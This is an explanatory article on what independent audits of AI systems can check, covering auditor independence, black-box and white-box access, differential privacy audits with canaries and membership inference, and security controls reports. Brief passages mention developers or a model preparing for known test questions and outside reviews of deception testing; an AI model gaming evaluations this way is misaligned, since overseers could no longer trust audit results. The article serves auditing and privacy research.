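# What Can Be Independently Audited in AI Systems: Privacy, Safety, Security and Ethics Testing, and the Sources of Data and Labour

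## What an independent audit is and what it can check

In an independent audit of an AI system, a body outside the developer checks the developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria. Such checks have long been used in other industries. Accountants audit company finances, and the US Environmental Protection Agency audits the fuel economy figures that car makers publish. AI auditing is much newer, but a few laws now require it. One is a New York City rule, in effect since 2023, that lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has recently tested them for bias. Where no law requires an audit, the developer mostly decides whether to allow one and how much access the auditor gets.

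*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, grew out of a 2019 workshop and includes a short list that still covers the field well. It suggests that outsiders could audit how much privacy protection a system guarantees; how thoroughly, and by what methods, its developer tested it for safety, security or ethical problems; and where the data, labour and other resources behind it came from.

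They were responding to a practical problem. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. Developers had legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as protecting commercial secrets and personal data, or keeping back details that would help someone misuse a system. But a developer that simply wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same reasons. A trusted outside auditor can get round this by examining the private material under secure conditions and publishing a judgement on the developer's claim.

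Six years later, secrecy is still a problem. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives much the same reasons why it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear exposing trade secrets.

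### The parts of an audit

An audit needs an auditor, a claim, criteria and evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, for example, asks whether a user can verify the privacy claims of a new system for translating sensitive documents. Suppose a law firm wants to use such a system, and the translation company claims that no customer's text will ever appear in another customer's translation. The criteria define what would break that claim, such as any run of ten words from one customer's contract appearing in another customer's output. The evidence might be the results of submitting marked contracts and trying to get the system to reproduce them, together with records of what the company stores. The auditor weighs the evidence against the criteria and signs the conclusion.

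Related activities lack one or more of these parts. An evaluation tests what a model does. Planting 10,000 marked contracts and finding that three come back is a useful evaluation, but it only produces a number. That number becomes evidence in an audit once someone compares it with the promise and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has had to make this distinction about its own work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything. Its work has since moved closer to auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first real audits of a frontier developer, though at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

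Red teaming is a structured hunt for flaws in which the testers adopt an attacker's mindset. The translation company's own staff can do it, and often would. If the red team extracts a contract, the promise is false, but if it extracts nothing, the law firm learns only that these testers failed. An auditor might then ask how skilled they were and how long they tried. Certification is a formal attestation that a product or organisation meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit, but an audit can also end in a damning report and no certificate. A transparency report is the developer's own account of its systems and practices. An auditor can check the claims in it, but the developer can publish it without any outside check.

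In practice, people use the word "audit" far more loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions from aviation: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault. They screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to the whole system around it. Only 58 qualified, about two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying one, and large gaps remained between the audits described and the traditional conditions. The third condition matters for the law firm because, even if the model never repeats a contract, the firm's contracts are still at risk if the surrounding service keeps every upload in an unprotected log.

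A more basic objection is that the claims themselves may not be fit to audit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that can be assessed with evidence and argument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, says that developers' claims about losing control of advanced AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first, much as scientists do. This seems right for these risks, which nobody has a settled way of measuring. The objection applies less to the translation company, whose promise is precise enough to disprove.

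### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor from outside the company may still have ties to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, who depend on the audited organisation to hire them, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who do not. Brundage and colleagues would require that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in the company, that the audit firm not rely heavily on any one client, that it keep auditing separate from consulting, and that people observe a cooling-off period when moving between the firm and the company. They consider a company's internal audit department too close to give credible assurance on its own. Anthropic likewise rules out evaluators who own its equity or depend on it financially or operationally.

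Critics think rules of this kind catch obvious conflicts of interest but miss ordinary ones. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, a standard from an association, the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father also has a stake in the company, and halfway through the evaluation the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard omits recent employment and pending job offers, has lenient rules on family ties, and cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access.

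*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) challenges the independence of METR, an AI evaluator. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. However, many of the people able to do this work hold shares in frontier AI companies or used to work there, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from holding direct equity and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs. This addresses shareholdings but does little about the power to withdraw access, which is probably the harder problem because no disclosure by the auditor removes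 it.

Control over publication is another form of dependence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and did. Readers therefore know that the evidence is missing, but they have to take the reasoning from it to METR's conclusions largely on trust. Cotra objects to this because outsiders cannot tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one without seeing the evidence.

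### Three kinds of claim

The aspects on the 2020 list call for different evidence. The translation company might make three claims:

- "The model does not reveal one customer's text to another."
- "Before release, our security team spent six weeks trying to extract customers' text and failed."
- "We trained the model only on licensed texts, and we paid the translators who corrected it."

The first is a claim about a property, meaning how the system behaves now. An auditor can measure this, and a second auditor can repeat the measurement. A single leaked contract refutes the claim, but tests without leaks can only confirm it to a degree. If an auditor draws *n* queries at random and none produces a leak, the true leak rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. So 50 clean queries still allow a rate of up to 6 percent, and 10,000 allow up to 0.03 percent. This limit applies only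 to queries like those in the sample, so it may not hold for an attacker, who does not pick queries at random.

The number of clean queries an audit needs depends on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis acts as a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system is private, a company with 50 clean queries passes. If the auditor presumes that it leaks more than once in a thousand queries, the company needs about 3,000 clean ones to pass. The presumption is a choice about criteria, and the auditor should make it before seeing any results, because the same data could pass or fail depending on that choice.

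The company's second statement is a claim about testing, so it concerns a past event. The auditor can repeat the six-week attack to see whether it fails now, but this doesn't show whether anyone tried it before release. To find that out, the auditor has to use test logs, dated model versions, the prompts the team used and the memories of the people involved. The auditor also has to look for unreported tests, because a team could run ten attacks and accurately report only the one that failed. Outsiders have begun to examine how companies test their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay at OpenAI in which staff of Transluce, another evaluation group, review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

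Claims about sources are the hardest of the three to check. The collecting, licensing and paying have already happened, and much of the proof is held by publishers, data brokers and labour contractors, who may have no obligation to share it with the auditor. Examining the product helps little, since a fluent translation reads the same whether or not a publisher granted a licence. If a company claims to have used "only" certain sources, the auditor also needs proof that the list is complete, which signed contracts can't provide because they don't rule out the use of other sources.

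### What different kinds of access reveal

The most limited form of access, called black-box access, lets auditors query a model and read its answers. Cen and Alur regard it as the minimum for any meaningful audit. Querying the finished system produces evidence of how it behaves. Inspecting the training data or method cannot settle this, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently. Black-box access also exposes few secrets, and the same test works on models of different designs.

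Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying is useful, but argue that it leaves too much hidden. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they find mainly the failures they thought to look for. They also cannot examine components separately. If the translation service never reveals a contract, the model may have retained nothing, or it may have retained a great deal that a filter keeps out of the output. In the second case, a thief who copied the model would have it without the filter.

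The two papers disagree most sharply over manipulation. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The guarantee therefore holds only if the auditor tests the system that customers actually get and neither the developer nor the model has prepared for the test.

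White-box access, which lets the auditor inspect a model's internals, removes some of these blind spots. The auditor can read the model's weights (the numbers set by training), watch its internal activity as it runs, and compute which small changes to an input would make a leak more likely. Training the model further can also reveal abilities that ordinary queries do not. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements between querying and full inspection. In one of them, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it, which partly addresses the concern about theft.

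Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the model. Casper and colleagues call it outside-the-box access, and include in it source code, training data, records of method and the results of internal tests. According to their comparison of techniques, even full white-box access to the model does not allow an auditor to evaluate the data or the development method. An auditor could have every weight of the translation model and still be unable to tell whether the six-week test took place.

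Cen and Alur recount a case from Facebook that illustrates the value of seeing the process. Around 2017 the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked about that weight at the start.

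Developers have recently begun to offer this broader access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, under a protocol that provides for discussions with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four groups, describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026): six people, four months, access within an agreed scope, and a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. That right is valuable because readers who know what the auditors could not see can judge how far to trust their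 conclusions.

### Two developers, one folder

An honest translation company and a deceptive one could give an auditor identical folders, each containing a privacy policy, a report on a six-week extraction test, a list of licensed training texts and a summary of payments to translators. The honest company's documents record what happened, while the deceptive company made its documents up. The auditor cannot tell the companies apart by reading the folders, however carefully, and needs evidence that would differ between the two companies and that the deceptive one could not easily forge.

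The auditor can test the privacy claim by attacking the model. The deceptive company may supply a cleaned-up copy, so the auditor should also open an ordinary customer account and compare that copy with the model customers use. To check the testing claim, the auditor can ask for the raw logs, choose at random which days to read, rerun some of the attacks and interview the engineers separately. Six weeks of false logs that agree with server records and five people's recollections are much harder to produce than one false report. The auditor can check the sources with the publishers and translators, whose records the company does not control. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for omissions through protected channels for whistleblowers and an accounting of computing power, which could reveal a large training run missing from the folder.

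*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) turns this reasoning into a scoring rule for audits of AI agents. The rule grades who performs the audit, the technical base it runs on and the evidence behind it, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An agent's own account of its conduct scores zero for evidence, so a perfectly independent auditor who reads only the folder scores min(3, 3, 0) = 0.

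Both companies might refuse to open their logs. The honest one may have a real trade secret in them, so a refusal alone does not show which company is dishonest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal against a company if the refusal is not adequately justified, and that disputes go to arbitration. The dispute is then about whether the company could have shown the logs to one auditor, on its own premises and under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing the secret.

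## Privacy guarantees and how outsiders test them

A translation company's model can leak information about a customer's contract without repeating any of its text. If someone who studies the model can tell that a particular merger agreement was in the training data, the merger is no longer secret. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's output. It restricts both leaks of the text itself and leaks about whether a document was in the training data. Because the limit is a number, outsiders can look for evidence that a system exceeds it.

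Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that differs from it only by the addition or removal of one person's data. A randomised procedure M, such as the training of a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

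S could be the set of models that complete "The buyer will be" with the name of the law firm's client. Suppose that 1 percent of training runs without the contract would produce such a model by chance. If epsilon is 1 and delta is negligible, adding the contract can raise that to at most about 2.7 percent, because e^1 is about 2.7.

### Epsilon, delta and the protected unit

Epsilon (ε) sets the size of the factor. At 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a person's data makes almost no difference. At 8 it is about 3,000, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls the worst-case implications of a number that large "dubious". Epsilon can also be read as a limit on guessing. If a coin toss decides whether a record goes into the training data, and delta is negligible, the probability that someone who sees the finished model guesses the result correctly is at most e^ε/(e^ε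 + 1). That is 73 percent at an epsilon of 1, 88 percent at 2 and 98 percent at 4.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance on top of that factor. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition even with epsilon at zero. With a million records and a delta of one in a thousand, it would expose about a thousand people. Delta therefore has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

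The protected unit is whatever D and D′ differ by, and it matters as much as epsilon. Suppose the translation company offers an epsilon of 1 per contract, and the law firm has uploaded 50 contracts. The standard rule for groups multiplies epsilon by the number of records, so the firm as a whole has an epsilon of 50. That gives it no meaningful protection, because e^50 is a 22-digit number. An epsilon of 1 per customer would cover all 50 contracts together. If the unit were a single sentence, even one contract would be poorly protected.

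Near and Darais (2023) explain in the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that two guarantees with the same epsilon and delta are not directly comparable if their units of privacy differ. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that to protect whole people, a company has to know which records came from the same person, so it must attach stable identifiers such as email addresses or user IDs to them. Protecting whole people is harder still with text, because a person's details can appear in documents that other people wrote.

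The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. It draws each batch of training examples at random and calculates separately how far each example would push the model. It shrinks any push above a fixed limit (clipping), then adds random noise scaled to that limit. A mathematical proof uses the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of training steps to set an upper bound on the true epsilon. According to *UniAud* (2025), a mistake in the sampling, clipping or noise can make the real risk higher than claimed.

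### How an attack becomes a number

An auditor approaches epsilon from the other side, by attacking the system and working out how large epsilon must be for the attack to have succeeded as often as it did. The classic procedure goes like this:

1. The auditor chooses a test record, called a canary. It is often an odd one, because models tend to remember oddities.
2. The auditor trains many models on the ordinary data and as many again on the same data plus the canary.
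3. For each model, the auditor runs a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model's behaviour whether the canary was in its training data. A simple attack measures the model's loss on the canary, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold.
4. The auditor counts the guesses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the attack guesses "member". The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among models trained without it.

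The conversion to epsilon comes straight from the definition. Let S be the set of models on which the attack guesses "member". Then P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the true positive rate and P[M(D) ∈ S] is the false positive rate, so differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack has a true positive rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and delta is negligible, epsilon is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. This would contradict a developer's claim that epsilon is 1, even though the attack misses four out of five members and is only about 60 percent accurate. An attack with 75 percent true positives and 25 percent false positives is 75 percent accurate, but it supports a bound of only ln 3, or about 1.1. Auditors therefore want attacks that are seldom wrong when they guess "member", even if they rarely make that guess.

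These rates come from a limited number of models, so luck could have inflated them. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which an attack produces one true positive and no false positives. Taken literally, those counts give an infinite epsilon, though two more trials could overturn that result. Auditors correct for this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to find the range of underlying rates compatible with an observed count. They put the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate into the formula.

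In the example, 100 models of each sort would give 20 true positives and 1 false positive. At 95 percent confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 12.7 percent and the false positive rate as high as 5.4 percent, so the auditor can report only that epsilon is at least about 0.8. With 1,000 models of each sort and the same observed rates, this lower bound rises to about 2.3, and with 100,000 it reaches 2.9.

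An auditor can also inflate the result by accident, by trying many thresholds and reporting the one that gives the highest epsilon. Choosing the threshold on one batch of models and running the audit on another avoids this. If the lower bound on epsilon then exceeds the claimed value, the system violates its guarantee at the stated confidence level. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) formalises this test. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that an auditor can instead hold epsilon fixed and test delta.

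### From Apple's phones to a single training run

An early audit of a deployed system relied on inspecting software rather than on an attack of this kind. In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some user data, such as new words and emojis, adding noise on the device before any data left it. Apple did not publish its epsilon, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked it out from the software on their own computers in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. They decompiled the program, traced it as it ran, read its configuration files and database, and changed settings to see what happened.

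They found that each item sent to Apple had a privacy loss, or epsilon, of 1 or 2, in line with the academic literature. But a person sends many items, and the losses add up. The settings allowed two new words a day at 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search item at 1, for a daily total of 16. The allowance was renewed daily and any unused part rolled over, so the permitted total after 30 days was 480. In practice, macOS did not yet seem to send the app links, which brought its daily figure down to 6, compared with 14 on iOS.

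Tang and colleagues also found changes that users could not have noticed. Between two minor versions of macOS, Apple doubled the number of new words it could collect each day, and a test version of iOS 11 raised the daily allowance for privacy loss by at least 29. They could confirm that the software used the epsilon in its settings, but found it hard to check from compiled code that the noise algorithms were correct. Their totals may also overstate the risk to users, because Apple said it attached no user identifiers to the reports and the calculation does not account for that. Even so, they showed that outsiders can audit a privacy system without the company's help when the relevant code runs on the customer's machine. This approach is not possible for a model trained in a company's data centre.

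Differences in units still made privacy guarantees hard to compare. Ted is writing things, the blog of privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, lists epsilons of 8 and 16 for Apple features that collect data from the Safari browser. Apple's documented unit is a single collection event, so Desfontaines had to restate the figures per user per day to compare them with other companies' guarantees.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the published privacy guarantee of Backpropagation Clipping, a new training method with open-source code. The method had a claimed epsilon of 0.21 (with delta at 10⁻⁵) and outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30. The researchers took MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and added one canary, an image with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it.

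The attack guessed "member" for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and for 174 of those trained without it. The ratio between those counts is 28, while an epsilon of 0.21 allows about 1.2. After a very strict correction for chance, the lower bound on epsilon was 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The team estimated that far fewer models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence, needing only 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor.

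The cause was a mistake in the code. Each example's contribution had already been divided by the batch size when the program clipped it, but the program divided by the batch size again when it set the noise. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes, so this was probably not a fluke.

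An auditor can train a thousand small digit classifiers, but nobody will train a large language model a thousand times for an audit. Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a model with a single training run. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model's outputs to rank the canaries by how likely they seem to have been included, guesses "in" for the top of the ranking and "out" for the bottom, and abstains on the rest. Differential privacy caps the chance of a correct guess at e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so too many correct guesses refute the claimed ε. For example, if 800 out of 1,000 guesses are right, ε is at least about 1.25 after correcting for chance.

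One test of a one-run audit used an image classifier with 5,000 canaries among its 50,000 training examples, which lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 76 percent. The auditor could see every intermediate version of the model and insert artificial canaries that each affected one internal number. For proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The system was working correctly, so the gaps between the proven values and the bounds show how much a one-run audit can miss even with this much access. The bounds were even looser when the auditor could insert only ordinary images and see only the final model.

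### What the newest audits can and cannot detect

Much of the work since then has tried to close those gaps. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats an audit as a message sent through a noisy channel and derives conditions under which one run can or cannot be enough. Its method gave tighter bounds from fewer observations and caught violations in flawed code. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) studies how to choose canaries for a one-run audit and describes how auditors can tighten the bound by assuming that privacy loss follows the pattern of Gaussian noise. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), however, points to experiments in which one-run audits of certain algorithms apparently stayed below the true value however many canaries the auditor used.

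Access still makes a large difference. *UniAud* reports that one-run audits that use only a model's outputs are much looser than those with access to its internals, and so may understate the risk. This is a problem because outsiders with little access most need a reliable test.

Better canaries can change the verdict of a privacy audit. For the Google Research study *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write plausible company emails at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more random. The resulting canaries are unusual enough for a model to memorise and close enough to normal text for it to learn. The team then fine-tuned a small model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, on emails from the energy company Enron, with very little privacy noise. They counted leakage as worrying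 if an attack could reach a true positive rate of 75 percent at a false positive rate of 25 percent. None of the older types of canary reached that threshold, but some of the new ones did, so an auditor using the older types would have missed the problem.

Auditors often arrive after training, when it is too late to plant canaries. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using identifiers that already occur in the training text as canaries. On a billion-parameter model with a stated epsilon of 5, the estimated lower bound on epsilon was about 0.09 in one setting. A bound that low is consistent with the stated value, but also with almost any other.

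### Why a failed attack proves so little

As with the translation company's promise, one successful attack refutes the guarantee, but a failed attack cannot confirm it. A failed attack is even weaker evidence here, because differential privacy covers every possible pair of datasets and an attack tries only one. Tramèr and colleagues say that if the image they chose for their experiment had not exposed the error, the guarantee would still have been unconfirmed, because it covers all images.

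There is disagreement about how to interpret the gap between a proven epsilon of 8 and an audited one of 3.5. The proof may be too pessimistic, in which case the system is safer than it looks, or the attack used in the audit may be too weak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* takes the first possibility seriously, because developers often have to accept a large proven epsilon to keep a model useful, and it proposes using audited privacy as an explicit target when designing algorithms. The Enron experiment gives reason to suspect the second, since the measured leakage rose when the researchers changed only the canaries. For a customer, the proven number is safer to rely on because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A low audited number is welcome, but a developer shouldn't advertise it as the guarantee.

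The proven number applies only to the algorithm on paper, and Backpropagation Clipping had a proof too. To confirm a guarantee, rather than merely fail to refute it, an auditor has to check that the proof is correct and that the code meets the proof's assumptions. For DP-SGD, that means reading how the code samples, clips and adds noise, and recalculating epsilon from the training settings.

Some of this checking can be automated. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on modern privacy software, which chains many components together. It proposes a grey-box "privacy debugger" that developers can run as they write the code. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simpler check. The combined gradient of a batch can never be larger than the number of examples multiplied by the claimed limit for each one, and the faulty code failed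 that test. Even after reviewing the code, an auditor still needs evidence that it is the code that trained the model.

### Checking a current guarantee: VaultGemma

The privacy guarantee for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025, is a good example of a claim that an auditor could work with. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), with an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. According to the accompanying report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model was the largest open-weight model yet trained with differential privacy from the start.

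NIST's Special Publication 800-226 provides the natural criteria for evaluating a differential privacy guarantee. In the final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common pitfalls, which it calls privacy hazards. In the draft, NIST starts with the guarantee itself, including epsilon and the unit of privacy, then covers the algorithms that deliver it and the surrounding conditions, such as who can see the raw data. NIST also warns there that a breach of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee.

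VaultGemma does well on the guarantee itself because Google states the unit precisely and explains its limits. Google's sampling could draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. If a short document fills part of seven sequences, the group rule gives it an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Most sources contributed a document fewer than three times, so seven copies is close to the worst case for a short text. Protection is weaker for longer documents, which spread over several sequences, and a person whose address appears on hundreds of web pages gets much less protection than "epsilon 2" suggests.

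The training data holds about 13 trillion tokens, or some 13 billion sequences, so a procedure that published one or two sequences outright could in principle satisfy a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Noisy training does not fail in this way, but readers can confirm that only from the details of the algorithm, not from the values of epsilon and delta.

Google has published the noise level, batch size, number of steps and software it used to calculate the guarantee, so a specialist can redo the calculation to check whether the algorithm delivers it. An auditor cannot tell from the finished weights whether the training run used those settings, and would need Google's code and logs to check.

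Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. It took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 percent of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training text under this test, but VaultGemma reproduced none. By the rule of thumb for clean queries, the true rate for samples like these is below about three in a million. Google ran this test itself, and outsiders would need the training text to repeat it. The test also detects only verbatim or near-verbatim copying, a much cruder failure than the ones differential privacy limits.

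The guarantee reduces the model's performance. Google puts VaultGemma's general usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. On a trivia test it scored 11 percent, against 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy of 43.2 percent for VaultGemma and 51.9 percent for Gemma 3 1B on one set of topics. Privacy noise may not explain all of the difference, because VaultGemma also used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

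NIST's guidelines do not settle whether an epsilon of 2 is good enough. In the draft, NIST described them as a first step towards standards and certification. When NIST released the final version, co-author Gary Howarth said there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness. An auditor can therefore use the guidelines to judge whether a claim is clear, complete and correctly implemented, but someone else has to decide how much privacy is enough.

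### Auditing a model that has no guarantee

Many models in everyday use are far larger than VaultGemma and come with no epsilon. Others have one that covers less than it seems to. The VaultGemma report warns about developers who apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on new data). The guarantee then covers only the new data, and the model can still output whatever it memorised earlier. An auditor who sees the word "private" on a product should ask which stage of training it refers to.

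Without a guarantee there is no claimed epsilon to refute, but the auditor can still measure leakage and compare it with whatever the company did promise. Mitchell and colleagues show how far this can go. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Enron emails after planting 3,000 canaries, and held back another 3,000 from the same source as a control group. They then ran two tests:

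- In the membership test, the attack guessed whether each canary had been in the training data. With ten copies of each canary planted, it could separate the two groups perfectly for the most effective canaries.
- In the reconstruction test, the model received the first 50 tokens of a canary and had to supply the next 10. The researchers subtracted the number of successes in the control group, since a model can sometimes guess the end of a sentence without having seen it.

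The same design suits personal data. One type of canary in the study was an invented person with a random name, age, address, job and phone number. If the model supplies the right ten-digit number when given the other details, it almost certainly memorised the canary, because a lucky guess is implausible and the number has no other source. Real personal details are harder to interpret, because a model may complete a real person's phone number from a memorised customer file or from a public website, and the auditor may not be able to tell which. Repetition also matters, so the auditor should plant some canaries once and others many times, as the study did with up to 30 copies.

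Some companies try to avoid the problem by keeping the model private and releasing only synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by the model. Mitchell and colleagues tested this too. They had the fine-tuned model generate 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those emails, and attacked the second model. Although the second model had not been trained on any canaries, the attack could still detect many of them and reconstruct some. Keeping the first model private reduced the leakage considerably but did not make the released data safe.

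The most useful audit for the translation company would begin before training. The auditor would plant invented contracts in the training data, some of them repeated, keep a matching set out of it, and test the finished model on both. If the model reproduced the planted contracts more often than the others, the promise would be broken. If it didn't, the law firm would have some reassurance, though Mitchell and colleagues call a good result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for treating a model as private, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD. The audit would not show how long the company keeps the contracts its customers upload, since that depends on its servers and not on the model.

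## Security and the handling of personal data

Even if a translation model never repeats a contract, a thief might copy the contracts from the company's servers. The law firm will therefore ask about security too, and the company will probably reply that it has strong safeguards and a certificate to prove it. That reply could mean that the safeguards exist, that they worked over some period, or that they would stop a capable attacker. Auditors check these claims in different ways, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

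### What a security claim can mean

Auditors call a safeguard a control. For example, a company might cancel people's access to its systems within a day of their leaving. In a design review, an auditor checks that this control exists by reading the policy and looking at the system settings, and judges whether it would work if staff followed it. SOC 2, a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), has a version of this review called a Type I report, which describes the controls on a single date.

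A SOC 2 Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor needs a list of everyone who left the organisation during that time and evidence of when each person lost access. Certification under ISO 27001, an international standard, means that an outside body found a working system for identifying and managing security risks. That body returns for yearly checks.

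A company could pass all of this and still run a web server with a flaw that lets strangers in. In a penetration test, specialists look for such flaws by trying to break in under agreed rules. As with red teaming, a failed attempt is weak evidence that the system is secure, especially because contracts often rule out methods that real attackers may well try, such as bribing staff or stealing laptops.

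### How a controls audit proceeds

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) uses servers in data centres to process AI requests from phones and computers, and Apple promises that its staff cannot see these requests. In June, the accounting firm EY (2026) gave an opinion on the controls Apple uses to check PCC servers and admit them to the service.

The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management chooses which categories the audit covers, and Apple left out availability and privacy. Omitting privacy looks odd for a service whose selling point is privacy, though the confidentiality criteria partly overlap with the privacy criteria.

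Apple's controls include five checks that every PCC server must pass before Apple issues the certificate that allows devices to trust it, and a rule that no employee can approve a server alone. The auditor tests controls like these by watching staff carry them out, inspecting records and repeating some checks. Apple's software can run a single check on a single server, so a person can redo it by hand. When a control operates thousands of times, auditors usually test a sample.

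If a control failed in a sampled case, such as a server receiving a certificate despite failing a check, the auditor records an exception. The auditor then asks why the control failed and whether another control caught the problem, and qualifies the opinion if the company no longer meets the criterion. A SOC 2 Type II report lists the tests and exceptions, but companies normally share it only in confidence. Apple's public document is a SOC 3 report, a shorter version without those details. Readers learn that EY considered the controls effective from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, but not how many servers it sampled or whether any failed.

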